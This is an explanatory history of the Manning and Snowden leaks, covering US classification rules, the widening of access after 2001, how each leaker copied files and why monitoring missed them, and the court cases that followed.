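# The Manning and Snowden disclosures and the power of privileged technical insiders

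## What happened in 2010 and 2013, and who were the two leakers?

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst serving in Iraq, gave more than 700,000 government files, most of them classified, to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large archive of secret files about how the agency intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Both were insiders, people with authorised access to an organisation's information, networks or premises. The two cases are worth studying together because both leakers had access to so much secret material despite holding fairly junior posts.

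### Manning and WikiLeaks

Manning, whom the Army then knew as Bradley Manning, was 22 at the start of 2010. She had deployed with her unit the previous autumn to a base east of Baghdad, where her job was to read field reports and work out what armed groups in the area were likely to do next. She did much of this on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for material classified up to Secret.

Manning sent WikiLeaks the first large batch of files at the beginning of February 2010. On 5 April the site published a video, filmed from an American helicopter, of an attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees and others. In May Manning told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had met online, what she had done. Lamo reported her, and the Army arrested her at the end of the month. WikiLeaks published military reports from Afghanistan in July and from Iraq in October, and in late November it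 began publishing the State Department's cables, the messages between American embassies and Washington. A court-martial sentenced Manning to 35 years in 2013, and she left prison in 2017 after President Obama shortened her sentence.

### Snowden and the journalists

The most detailed official account of Snowden's career is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), which is hostile to him. The committee called him a "serial exaggerator and fabricator", but its staff did not interview him or his co-workers and relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with those co-workers. The committee also accused him of never having earned a high-school equivalency diploma, while conceding in a footnote that one of his associates claimed to have seen official records of the diploma. The review's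 dates and job titles come largely from the NSA's timeline and are safer to use than its judgments of character.

Snowden, born in 1983, left Army Reserve training after five months and became a security guard at a University of Maryland language centre, which sponsored his Top Secret clearance. In August 2006, after less than a year as a contractor on a CIA project, he joined the CIA itself in an entry-level computer support job. The agency posted him to Europe, where his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his conduct in about six months. From May 2009 he worked on NSA contracts for Dell, mostly as a system administrator, and at the end of March 2012 he moved to the NSA's centre in Hawaii to do the same kind of work. He was copying files in bulk by July 2012 at the latest. In late March 2013 he changed employers to become an analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton,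 in a unit that helped defend US military networks against foreign hackers.

*What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026), a Libroot.org history of the files, describes how Snowden reached journalists. In December 2012 he asked Glenn Greenwald, a columnist for the *Guardian*, to set up an encrypted channel, which Greenwald did not know how to do. In January he turned to Laura Poitras, a documentary filmmaker, who brought in the reporter Barton Gellman. On 21 May 2013 Snowden sent Poitras and Gellman the keys to an encrypted archive of about 50,000 documents. By then he had told his supervisor he needed medical leave and gone to Hong Kong. Greenwald got his copy from Poitras on 1 June, on the way to the airport, and first read it on the flight to Hong Kong to meet Snowden. In a hotel room there, Snowden gave Ewen MacAskill, also of the *Guardian*, files from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart.

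The *Guardian* published its first story on the evening of 5 June 2013 in Washington, when it was already 6 June in London, so accounts differ on the date. Snowden named himself as the source on 9 June. *Der Spiegel* obtained its files from Poitras that summer, and the *New York Times* and ProPublica obtained theirs from the *Guardian*.

Estimates of how many documents Snowden leaked differ partly because some count what he took and others what journalists received. The *Guardian* put its own holding at around 58,000. The House Intelligence Committee's figure of 1.5 million is the number officials believe he removed from two classified networks, one of them NSANet, the NSA's internal network. No newsroom has reported holding close to that many. Greenwald, who has kept a copy, spoke in 2023 of hundreds of thousands of documents, perhaps more.

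### Classification, clearances and need to know

Congress has legislated on parts of the secrecy system, but presidents have more regularly set the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governed Snowden's access. Most of it took effect in late June 2010, a few weeks after Manning's arrest, but the order it replaced had the same three classification levels and basic conditions for access.

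Information is classified as Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage. Officials may not classify anything to hide violations of law or to spare an agency embarrassment, a prohibition that matters a good deal to people who defend leaks.

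A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency must have found them eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. They must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need to know, which means someone in the executive branch has determined that they need that specific information to carry out a lawful government task.

Agencies decide whether to grant a security clearance by predicting a person's behavior from incomplete files, and they seldom refuse. The NSA denied 5.7 percent of its cases in the 2012 fiscal year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2012 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2013). A contractor completed Snowden's periodic background check in 2011 and found nothing against him. Counterintelligence officials later judged the check incomplete because the investigators had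 not spoken to his CIA supervisor and their only character references were his mother and his girlfriend.

The need-to-know rule has a different weakness. In principle, someone decides for each secret whether a person's work requires seeing it. On a computer network, that decision is usually a setting on a folder or server, and an agency that opens a server to every account on the network has in practice made the decision for everyone at once.

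### How access widened after 2001

Agencies opened those servers in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, the CIA and the FBI each held fragments of information about the hijackers that the other lacked. The official commission on the attacks concluded in 2004 that excessive secrecy between agencies had done real harm, and urged them to share information by default. Congress wrote much of that advice into law the same year. The State Department made a large share of its cables available on SIPRNet so that soldiers and analysts elsewhere in government could search them. As a result, an Army analyst near Baghdad could open embassy reports from countries that had nothing to do with her work.

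Obama's order shows the same preference. Agency heads must make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions, and one agency may generally pass new material to another without asking the agency that produced it. Agency heads must also prevent unnecessary access. The order left them to decide how to reconcile these duties, and before 2010 most of the pressure had been to share.

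The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that 4.7 million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2010, the year of Manning's disclosures, a count the government had revised upwards. On 1 October 2012, a few months after Snowden began copying files in Hawaii, the count was 4,917,751, including about 1.4 million people eligible for access to Top Secret material. These figures overstate actual access because they include people whose jobs at the time involved no secrets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* was the first to separate people who had access from those who were only eligible, and found that about 3.1 million had access on 1 October 2012.

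### Why agencies employ contractors

About 1.07 million of the people eligible for a security clearance in October 2012 worked for private companies, a little over a fifth of the total. Company employees made up about a third of the people eligible for Top Secret clearance.

The intelligence agencies had shrunk after the Cold War and had to grow quickly after 2001. Companies that already employed people with security clearances could supply staff much faster than the government could recruit and vet them, and a contract is easier to end than a civil-service job. Computing was an obvious candidate for contracting out because it requires the same skills that banks and airlines hire for. In 2001 the NSA hired a group of companies to run much of its office computing.

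Pay also gave Snowden a reason to choose contracting. The NSA offered him a staff job in its hacking unit at about $70,000, but according to the House Intelligence Committee, he thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000. He turned to Booz Allen instead. A contractor in such a post works in the same building as government staff, uses the same networks and needs the same clearance, so whether someone is a contractor is a poor guide to how much they can see.

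### What a system administrator does

A system administrator installs, configures, backs up and repairs the computers that other people use. The job requires unusual access regardless of rank. When an ordinary user tries to open a file, the computer checks a list of the accounts allowed to open it, and the administrator maintains that list. A backup has to copy every file, including those the administrator should not read. The administrator also has to move everyone's documents when an office changes servers, and go into other people's storage to restore deleted folders.

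Accounts that can do these things belong to privileged users, who have more rights than ordinary users. Security engineers try to limit them with the rule of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access its task requires. The rule is harder to apply to an administrator, who maintains the whole machine, than to a payroll clerk. An administrator needs to move files but not to read them, yet most ordinary systems allow both unless someone has encrypted the contents.

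Snowden's duties in Hawaii were typical. He moved large numbers of files between servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and installed updates. In June 2012 he installed a security patch on a group of classified servers. The servers crashed, and several NSA sites lost network access. A manager complained that he had not tested the patch first. Snowden was a low-ranking contractor at the time, but one of his routine actions could interrupt the work of people far above him.

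Manning was an ordinary user without administrator rights, and she could reach what she took because the network made it available to a great many people. Snowden's administrator rights let him search colleagues' personal network drives, which an ordinary user could not have done. He also took documents that he could open through his last post, as an analyst. Still, the two cases call for different remedies. An agency can guard against a leak like Manning's by limiting what ordinary accounts can open, though this would somewhat reduce information sharing. Those limits do much less to prevent a leak like Snowden's, because someone still needs administrator rights to run the systems.

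### Four terms from surveillance law

Most of the argument over Snowden's files turns on a handful of legal terms.

**FISA**, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, requires the government to get a court order for most intelligence wiretapping inside the United States. Congress passed it after inquiries in the 1970s found that the FBI, the CIA and the NSA had spied on Americans for years without court orders.

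**The FISA Court** consists of federal judges, chosen by the Chief Justice, who sit in secret and rule on the government's applications under that law. In 2013 they ordinarily heard only from the government's lawyers.

**Section 215** of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI seek FISA Court orders requiring companies to hand over records relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Until 2015 the government used it to collect Americans' telephone metadata in bulk, which showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

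**Section 702**, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government target the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The government obtains these communications from American companies without an individual warrant for each target. It also gathers the messages of Americans who write to or phone those targets, which officials call incidental collection.

### Snowden's charges and exile

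Federal prosecutors filed a sealed criminal complaint against Snowden on 14 June 2013, nine days after the first story, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prosecutors file Espionage Act charges against Edward Snowden*. They made it public on 21 June. The complaint charges him with theft of government property and two violations of the Espionage Act of 1917, and each of the three charges carries a maximum of ten years in prison. The Knight Institute's *Criminal Compl. re: Edward Snowden* (2013) identifies the Espionage Act provisions as sections 793(d) and 798(a)(3). Section 793(d) covers people who lawfully hold national defence information and pass it to someone not entitled to receive it. Section 798(a)(3) covers the disclosure of classified information about communications intelligence, which the NSA collects.

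On 23 June 2013 Snowden flew from Hong Kong to Moscow, and the next day he failed to appear on a flight to Havana. The US government had cancelled his passport, and the Russian authorities confined him to the airport's transit area for 39 days. Russia granted him a year's asylum on 1 August 2013, a three-year residence permit in 2014 and permanent residency in 2020. President Putin signed a decree making him a Russian citizen on 26 September 2022.

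Snowden has never returned to face the charges. On 30 October 2026, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported in *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* that his wife and children were applying for Russian citizenship. The information came from his lawyer, Anatoly Kucherena, who told the state news agency TASS that they were going through the standard procedure and that neither they nor Snowden had received special treatment.

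## How did Manning copy the files, and what did they show?

The fullest account of how Manning took the files is the statement she wrote in detention and read to a military judge, Colonel Denise Lind, on 28 February 2013, the day she pleaded guilty to some of the charges. The journalist Alexa O'Brien transcribed it in *Transcript*, missing an occasional word, and Manning's lawyer later released a redacted copy, as the Federation of American Scientists (2013) reported. Manning was under oath, but she was also explaining herself to the person who would sentence her. Her account can be checked against FindLaw's *United States, Appellee v. Private First Class Bradley E. Manning*, the opinion in which the Army Court of Criminal Appeals upheld her conviction. The appeal judges had the forensic evidence and were less generous to her.

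### The workroom at Forward Operating Base Hammer

Manning's section worked in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a room secured for handling secrets. Captain Casey Fulton, an officer there, described it at a pretrial hearing in December 2011. O'Brien published the testimony from an anonymous journalist's notes. The SCIF was an open room full of computers, with a smaller section to one side. The computers connected to two networks, SIPRNet and an unclassified one called NIPRNet. Analysts needed a Top Secret clearance, but Fulton said they could not open anything classified above Secret. None of the files Manning leaked had a higher marking than that.

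Manning worked on two SIPRNet laptops, one of which she shared with another soldier. To get her account, she had agreed to use the network only for official purposes, protect classified information and add no unauthorised software. Little else restricted her. She had unlimited access to the Army's databases of reports from both wars, and her superiors expected analysts to search widely. Fulton said there were no restrictions on what a soldier could pull from the section's shared drive. There were too few supervisors to watch everyone all day, so the officers relied on soldiers to protect the material as the Army had trained them to.

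The Army had blocked one obvious way to copy files. David Shaver, its lead forensic examiner on the case, found that the USB ports on both laptops no longer worked, according to O'Brien's record of the next day's hearing. But the laptops could still burn compact discs, because the brigade needed a way to give files to the Iraqis. Fulton said soldiers were allowed to burn discs only for that purpose.

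Manning told Adrian Lamo, the former hacker who reported her, that nobody followed this rule. Soldiers carried music and films in and out on unmarked discs and watched music videos at their desks. She described bringing in a rewritable disc labelled something like "Lady Gaga", erasing the songs and filling it with files. She did not repeat that story in her plea statement. There she described making backup discs because the laptops kept crashing, marking the discs with their classification and leaving them in the open. Both accounts may be true, because they may concern different files. Lamo had asked her about the diplomatic cables, and the backup discs held military reports.

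### How the war logs left the room

Those reports were "significant activity" reports, which soldiers call SigActs. When a patrol hit a bomb or got into a firefight, a junior soldier wrote a short report. Each headquarters above added to it or corrected it, and it was final within a day or two. From late December 2009 to early January 2010, Manning exported the reports from the Iraq and Afghanistan databases, one month's reports at a time, while she did other work. She compressed them with a free program she had downloaded from the internet and carried to SIPRNet on a disc. Once compressed, the reports from both wars fitted on one rewritable disc.

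On 8 January 2010, Manning put the disc in the cargo pocket of her uniform at the end of her shift, walked to her quarters and copied it to her own laptop. She returned the disc to the conference room at the start of her next shift. She said she had made it as a backup and had not yet decided what to do with the reports. The appeal judges found that she already meant to send the copies to WikiLeaks when she took them.

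Later that month she flew to the United States on leave with the reports on a camera's memory card. She said she first tried the press. A reporter at the *Washington Post* talked to her for about five minutes and, she thought, did not take her seriously. She left a message on the *New York Times* tip line and got no reply. A blizzard kept her from visiting Politico. On 3 February, while still on leave in Maryland, she uploaded the reports to WikiLeaks using Tor, software that hides a user's identity and location. She attached a note suggesting that WikiLeaks hold the material for some months while it worked out how to release so much data and protect its source.

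Back in Iraq, she sent WikiLeaks more files in batches over the next two months. These included one cable about Iceland's banking crisis, the helicopter video, the Guantanamo files, two memoranda from an intelligence agency and an investigation into an airstrike in Afghanistan. Iraqi police had also detained 15 people over a pamphlet, and officers told her to drop the matter. She then sent WikiLeaks papers on the detainees, but it did not publish them.

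Manning and the appeal judges differ most over her contact at WikiLeaks. She chatted almost daily with someone she called Nathaniel, who she believed was probably WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, one of his colleagues, or someone acting for them. She told the court that nobody at WikiLeaks had pressed her for more and that the decisions were her own. The appeal judges identified the contact as Assange and said she had asked him to help her get around SIPRNet's security so that she could browse it anonymously. She could already open the files she wanted, but browsing anonymously would have helped her avoid detection. Manning did not mention the request in her plea statement.

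She had reason to worry about the records the servers kept. She leaked a 2008 report by the Army Counterintelligence Center on WikiLeaks itself, which the site posted on 15 March 2010. A web developer at the centre had written software that recorded the network address of every computer that opened one of its reports, mainly to find out which ones were popular, according to his testimony in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's trial transcript, *United States vs. PFC Bradley E. Manning* (2013). On 17 March, before Manning had begun copying the main set of diplomatic cables, the developer pulled the list for the leaked report. It showed four visits from Manning's two laptops, but he did not know whose addresses they were. His superiors passed the list to investigators only after the investigators contacted them.

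### The State Department's database

The cables were on a website called Net-Centric Diplomacy, which the State Department ran on SIPRNet as part of the push to share information after 2001. Diplomats put a cable on the site by adding the caption SIPDIS. Manning had read the department's published guidance, which said that a cable with this caption could not also have a caption restricting its distribution. The most sensitive messages therefore stayed off the site. Marguerite Coffey, a State Department official who led a review after the leak, confirmed at a June 2012 hearing that the department could share SIPDIS cables with outsiders. According to O'Brien's transcript, she knew of no password on the database. The department took the database off SIPRNet after the leak.

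In late December 2009, Captain Steven Lim emailed Manning's whole intelligence section a link to the diplomatic cables and told them to read the cables and use them in their work. Manning read nearly all the cables on Iraq, then moved on to other countries out of curiosity.

Opening a quarter of a million cables one by one would have taken too long, so Manning used wget, a free program that can download every file on a list of web addresses. She had already used it in early March to collect the Guantanamo files. For the cables, she left it running in the background from 28 March to 9 April while she did her ordinary work. It downloaded roughly 19,000 cables a day on average, and nobody stopped it. She took the disc to her quarters on 10 April and uploaded the cables.

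The appeal judges wrote that the larger file was corrupted and that Manning could not upload everything. She said the April upload had worked and only a later batch, downloaded on 3 May, was damaged. Her version fits the evidence better. She said the April batch ended with cables dated 28 February 2010, and the collection that WikiLeaks eventually published ends on that date. Shaver did find a damaged file of cables on one of her laptops, but none of its cables matched those on the WikiLeaks site.

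### Did using wget break the law on hacking?

Prosecutors charged Manning under both the Espionage Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The computer law covers a person who "exceeds authorized access", which it defines as using permitted access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". Manning was entitled to read every cable on the site, and the government never disputed that.

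Prosecutors first argued that Manning had exceeded her authorised access by taking the cables for a forbidden purpose. Lind rejected this argument in June 2012, ruling that the law punishes people who break limits on access to information, not limits on its later use. Prosecutors then argued that wget was an unauthorised program and that Manning had exceeded her access by using it.

Her lawyers replied in a *Renewed Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State an Offense* (2012) with the example of a soldier who installs Firefox when the Army allows only Internet Explorer, and uses it to read a cable he could have read anyway. He may have broken a software rule, and the Army can punish him for that, but he has not read anything that was closed to him. They also pointed out that the Army permitted wget on some of its servers.

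The trial evidence on the software rules was mixed. O'Brien's *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013* (2013) reports that Shaver conceded wget is not a hacking tool and needs no administrator rights. Testimony from Shaver and the soldier who shared Manning's laptop also established that no rule specifically banned putting a program on one's own desktop, but the user agreement forbade unauthorised software in general terms.

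Lind convicted her, reasoning that a restriction on access can cover how someone accesses the information. The appeal judges agreed. In their view, wget had bypassed the site's normal pages and fetched the files straight from the server. They said the case would have been different if Manning had clicked through to each cable and downloaded it by hand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had argued to the judges that breaking a written policy about software is not a computer crime.

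I think most readers of the later case law would say that the defence had the stronger argument, because the site's pages were not a barrier.

Any SIPRNet user could open the files that Manning collected with wget, a program that made copying them faster. The Supreme Court has since weakened the appeal judges' reasoning. In 2021 it overturned the conviction of a police sergeant who had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the case also depended on the meaning of the word "so". The government read it as covering any limit on the manner or circumstances of access. The majority held that it refers only to obtaining information by computer, and that the law applies when someone enters files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The Dissenter's *US Supreme Court Decision Limits How Prosecutors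 May Use Anti-Hacking Law* concludes that prosecutors would probably fail to convict Manning on this charge today. That is likely but not certain, because the Court did not decide whether a written policy, without any technical lock, can put information off limits.

The dispute made little difference to Manning's punishment, since most of her other convictions did not depend on it. But it does show how weakly the cables were protected. The State Department had decided that soldiers could read any of them, and the only barrier to taking them all was a general rule about software.

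### The Baghdad video

WikiLeaks published the helicopter video on 5 April 2010, in a full version of about 39 minutes and a shorter edit titled *Collateral Murder*. The crew of an American Apache helicopter filmed a group of men in a Baghdad street on 12 July 2007, took them for insurgents and opened fire. Two of the men, photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen and driver Saeed Chmagh, worked for the news agency Reuters. When a van stopped to pick up a wounded man, the crew asked for permission to fire again and got it. The attack killed about a dozen people and wounded two children in the van.

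Reuters had requested the video under the Freedom of Information Act but not received it. Manning's colleagues had found a copy on the shared drive and were arguing about whether the second attack broke the rules of engagement. She looked up the news reports, learned of the request and at first planned to give Reuters a copy herself. At her plea hearing she confirmed to Lind that the video was not classified, although it was on a classified network.

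An Army investigation in 2007 had cleared the crew. It found that they had mistaken the journalists' cameras for weapons and that soldiers had recovered weapons at the scene. Critics of WikiLeaks complained that the short edit gave viewers little chance to notice that some of the men appeared to be armed. That objection applies much more to the first burst of fire than to the attack on the van, whose occupants were helping a wounded man.

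### The Afghan war logs

On 25 July 2010 WikiLeaks published about 75,000 of the roughly 92,000 Afghan reports it held. The *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* had been working on the reports for weeks and published their own stories the same day. WikiLeaks held back some 15,000 reports for further checking, but those it published still named Afghans who had helped American forces. The later argument about harm centred on these names.

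The *Guardian* counted 144 incidents in which coalition forces had killed or wounded civilians, with at least 195 deaths. Many were small incidents that the news had never reported, such as soldiers shooting at a car or motorcycle that came too close to a convoy. The logs also described the work of Task Force 373, a special operations unit that hunted people on a kill-or-capture list. In June 2007 the unit, looking for an al-Qaeda commander, fired rockets at a compound in Paktika province and then found seven children dead.

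A SigAct records the first impressions of the side that did the shooting, so the Afghan files are good evidence of what soldiers reported at the time but weaker evidence of who the dead were.

### The Iraq war logs

The much larger Iraq release followed on 22 October 2010, with 391,832 reports covering 2004 to 2009. This time WikiLeaks removed names before publication. The reports recorded about 109,000 violent deaths and classed some 66,000 of them as civilian. The logs are not an official total, but they showed that the Army had been recording many civilian deaths one by one, although American officials had often said that they kept no count of Iraqi civilians killed.

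Iraq Body Count, a British group that had used press and official reports to count civilian deaths since 2003, compared a sample of the logs with its own list. It estimated that the logs contained about 15,000 civilian deaths that nobody had made public. Most were in incidents that killed one or two people, which reporters in a city with several bombings a day were likely to miss. But the logs omitted all civilian deaths from the two American assaults on Fallujah in 2004, where Iraq Body Count had found more than 1,200.

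The second major finding was Frago 242, an order the Army issued in June 2004. "Frago" is short for "fragmentary order", a brief change to existing instructions. The order told troops who learned of detainee abuse to make an initial report but, if coalition forces had not taken part, not to investigate further unless a higher headquarters told them to. Its effect shows in hundreds of later reports, in which soldiers describe prisoners whom Iraqi police or troops had beaten, burned or given electric shocks, and then close the matter. The Pentagon answered that its soldiers had to report such abuse and that investigating it was up to the Iraqi authorities, although in many of these cases those authorities commanded the accused men.

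### The diplomatic cables

WikiLeaks and five newspapers began publishing the cables on 28 November 2010. The full set contained 251,287 messages from more than 250 embassies and consulates, most of them written in the previous few years. A little over half were unclassified, though Manning told the court that the vast majority were. About 102,000 were Confidential and 15,652 were Secret. The newspapers released only a small selection at first and removed the names of people whom publication might endanger.

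One directive, sent in July 2009 under Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's name, called for American diplomats to collect personal details about senior United Nations officials, including credit card numbers, passwords and biometric data. The State Department said that intelligence agencies had drawn up the list and that diplomats did not have to act on it. Even so, the request made diplomacy harder to distinguish from spying, and it was difficult to reconcile with the treaties that protect the United Nations.

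Another cable recorded a meeting in January 2010 between General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in the region, and President Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen. The United States had been secretly bombing al-Qaeda targets in Yemen, and Saleh promised to keep saying that the bombs were Yemen's own, as his government had been telling its parliament and public.

Most of the cables were much more routine than these. Manning called them a catalogue of cliques and gossip, and she thought they would embarrass the government without damaging it. But she admitted that the cables were the only files she was not absolutely certain were harmless.

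### The Guantanamo files

On 25 April 2011 WikiLeaks began publishing more than 700 assessments of people the United States had held in its prison at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. Each is a memo describing who the detainee was, how he was captured, what officials believed he had done and how dangerous they thought he was. Manning had thought the assessments had little intelligence value because they were several years old and named no sources. Her contact at WikiLeaks thought they might help the detainees' lawyers.

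The assessments showed that the grounds for holding some prisoners had been weak. One detainee was an 89-year-old Afghan with dementia. Another, Sami al-Hajj, was a cameraman for the television network Al Jazeera. The United States held him for six years, and his file listed the network's training, equipment and newsgathering among the subjects interrogators wanted to question him about. The allegations in the files also need careful reading, because they are presented as settled fact and many came from other prisoners, some of whom interrogators had mistreated.

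### How the unredacted cables came out

By the summer of 2011 most of the cables were still unpublished. The full set then became public through a series of mistakes. In 2010 Assange had given David Leigh, a *Guardian* journalist, access to an encrypted file of all the cables, along with the password. The file stayed on a WikiLeaks server. When the site came under attack that December, supporters copied its contents, including the encrypted file, across the internet to keep the site available.

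In February 2011 Leigh and his colleague Luke Harding published a book about WikiLeaks that included the password. The *Guardian* said Assange had told Leigh the password was temporary. WikiLeaks blamed the newspaper for publishing it. Neither side seems to have realised that the file it opened was in circulation. In late August a German weekly, *der Freitag*, reported that the file and its password could both be found online, and within days readers had matched the password to the file. Another site, Cryptome, posted the cables on 1 September, and WikiLeaks published the whole set, including names, the next day.

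WikiLeaks argued that the cables were already public and that people named in them deserved to know. Its five newspaper partners jointly condemned the decision to publish them, because a searchable archive made the names much easier to find. Manning had been in custody for more than a year by then and had no part in the decision.

### The court-martial

Manning faced 22 counts. On 28 February 2013 she pleaded guilty to reduced versions of ten, which together carried up to 20 years, without an agreement with the prosecutors about her sentence. She admitted that she had possessed the files without authority and given them to someone not entitled to them, and that this had discredited the Army. She did not admit that the files concerned national defence or that she had reason to believe they could injure the United States, both elements of the Espionage Act charges. The prosecutors went ahead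 with the full charges, and Lind tried the case without a jury that June and July.

The most serious charge was aiding the enemy, which carried a possible life sentence. Prosecutors argued that Manning knew al-Qaeda members would read whatever WikiLeaks published. They relied partly on the Army's 2008 report about the site, which warned of that danger. They did not claim that she had dealt with al-Qaeda. The defence pointed out that the report's title ended in a question mark, and a witness from the centre that produced the report agreed that analysts at the time could not confirm that any enemy was using the site. The lead investigator said he had found no sign that Manning had been paid, had dealt with a foreign intelligence service or had tried to help an enemy. Press-freedom groups feared that a conviction would expose anyone who gave secrets to a newspaper to the same charge, because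 enemies also read newspapers.

On 30 July 2013 Lind acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy. She also acquitted her of sending WikiLeaks a video of an Afghan airstrike in the first weeks of her deployment. That charge implied that Manning had begun leaking well before she said she did. Lind convicted her on the other 20 counts, including six under the Espionage Act and five of theft. The defence had objected to the theft counts because the government still had all its files. The appeal judges answered that the copies were government records too, and that by taking them Manning had deprived the government of exclusive use of the information.

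The prosecutors asked for 60 years. On 21 August Lind sentenced Manning to 35, with a dishonourable discharge and the loss of her pay and rank. Lind took 1,293 days off the sentence for time in custody, including 112 extra days as compensation for unlawfully harsh treatment before the trial. The next day Manning announced that she was a woman and wanted to be called Chelsea.

President Obama commuted Manning's sentence on 17 January 2017 to the time she had served plus 120 days, and she left prison that May, about seven years after her arrest. He said her sentence was disproportionate to the sentences other leakers had received. The commutation left her convictions in place, and she kept fighting them. The Army appeals court ruled against her on 31 May 2018 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Military Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Manning*, 2018). It held that the Espionage Act was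 neither too vague nor too broad, and that the First Amendment gave her no right to disclose the files. In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring with her to obtain and disclose national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to the five years he had already spent in a British prison.

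## How did Snowden reach the NSA's files?

Unlike Manning, Snowden took many files that most of his colleagues could not open. His administrator rights gave him much of this access, but he also used ordinary download programs and at least one colleague's login.

Snowden has never stood trial, so no judge has weighed the forensic evidence as Colonel Lind did in Manning's case. The House Intelligence Committee wrote the fullest official account, which draws on NSA papers and has many blacked-out passages. Snowden gave his own version in a memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019). The two accounts differ sharply on his motives but much less on his methods.

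### The job in the tunnel

From the end of March 2012, Snowden worked for Dell in the Kunia "tunnel", an underground aircraft assembly plant from the Second World War. Most of the NSA's Hawaii staff had moved to a new building at the start of that year, but technical support stayed behind. He moved files between servers and helped other staff with their software. NSA emails reported by VICE News show that in August 2012 he gave technical support on templates for surveillance under FISA.

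In his memoir, Snowden describes another project, which he called Heartbeat, that looked for new documents on internal sites and put them into a feed for other staff. If he ran such a system, he had a good reason to run a program that scanned large parts of the network. The committee did not mention Heartbeat in the text it released, and Snowden has an interest in presenting his copying as an offshoot of useful work.

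### Copying whole websites

Snowden began with wget, the program Manning had used, and a similar one called DownThemAll. Administrators on the NSA's networks already had both programs because they needed to move large numbers of files over slow or unreliable connections. Snowden sometimes wrote a short script to list the web addresses for the programs to fetch. If a site numbered its pages in order, the script generated every address in the series and the program downloaded all the pages.

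These programs copied everything on the pages he pointed them at, including pages that belonged to other intelligence agencies, rather than picking out files about the surveillance of Americans.

He then used his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal network drives and copy what interested him. Some of the drives belonged to people who were deciding whether to hire him for another job. The committee found that he had looked on those drives for files about hiring and promotion, which is hard to explain as a search for evidence of illegal surveillance.

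The committee dated the start of the mass copying to 12 July 2012, about two weeks after a manager reprimanded Snowden over an angry email. It used the date to argue that a workplace grievance had prompted the copying, and to dispute Snowden's statement that his "breaking point" was testimony to Congress in March 2013 by James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence. According to emptywheel's *Working Thread* (2016), a critical page-by-page commentary on the committee's review, Snowden says the July copying was part of his job of transferring documents to Hawaii.

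Clapper's testimony cannot have started the leak, because Snowden had already contacted Glenn Greenwald in December 2012. The dates also count against the grievance theory, since Reuters reported that Snowden began downloading documents about surveillance in April 2012, two months before the quarrel.

### Why the copying looked like work

Snowden could reach the files because he was an administrator, and the settings that limit other users to what they need to know do not stop administrators. That access does not explain why nobody noticed him copying so many files.

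Snowden was able to copy the files partly because doing so produced much the same network traffic as an honest administrator moving data between servers would have. The committee found that his copying therefore set off none of the NSA's alerts for abnormal traffic. He had permission to transfer data in bulk within the network, but not to take it out.

In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive was far fuller than most and asked what he was doing. Snowden named a task that fitted his job. According to The Guardian's *Snowden used simple technology to mine NSA computer networks* (2014), agency officials also briefly challenged him about his automated downloading, and he persuaded them that it was legitimate. A security writer quoted in *Web Crawler Helped Snowden Find Classified NSA Files in SharePoint* (Schwartz, 2014) thought they had taken his explanation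 at face value because he was an administrator with legitimate access to the sites he was copying.

### What Hawaii could not see

After Manning's leaks, the White House told the intelligence agencies to install software that would watch for unusual behaviour on classified computers. The NSA had not installed the latest version in Hawaii when Snowden worked there. Officials told Reuters that the main reason was that the site lacked the bandwidth to carry the extra traffic comfortably (Dawn, *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked*, 2013). The NSA's headquarters in Maryland did have such monitoring, and one intelligence official said Snowden was "either very lucky or very strategic" to have been in Hawaii.

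The NSA logged what people did on its networks. Investigators can use logs to work out afterwards what someone opened, but logs can help stop a theft only if a person or a program is checking them at the time. It is also unclear how much the missing software would have helped, because it would have had to tell theft from maintenance, and two groups of people who questioned Snowden directly had failed to do that.

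Investigators said the copying was unsophisticated and should have been easy to detect, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in part by the Durango Herald. They could not explain why a web crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, had raised no suspicion on a highly classified system. One explanation is that the NSA had built its defences against foreign hackers and assumed that anyone already inside belonged there.

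### Getting the files out of the building

The files Snowden had copied to his own network drive were still on the NSA's network. The Hawaii site was replacing its desktop computers with "thin clients", which are little more than a screen and keyboard connected to a server that does the computing and stores the files. In late August 2012 Snowden asked for a hybrid, a full desktop computer with its own hard drive that was set up to work like a thin client. The site had recently bought a lot of desktop computers and wanted to use them, so this arrangement was common and he needed no special approval.

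The committee called the hybrid machine a loophole, but officials blacked out most of the explanation. The committee did say that the NSA recorded everything a user did on a full desktop computer while the computer was connected to the network. Snowden's memoir suggests how he got around this. According to a summary by Shortform, he said he needed to test whether Heartbeat worked on older computers, moved the files onto them and was careful about which networks he connected them to.

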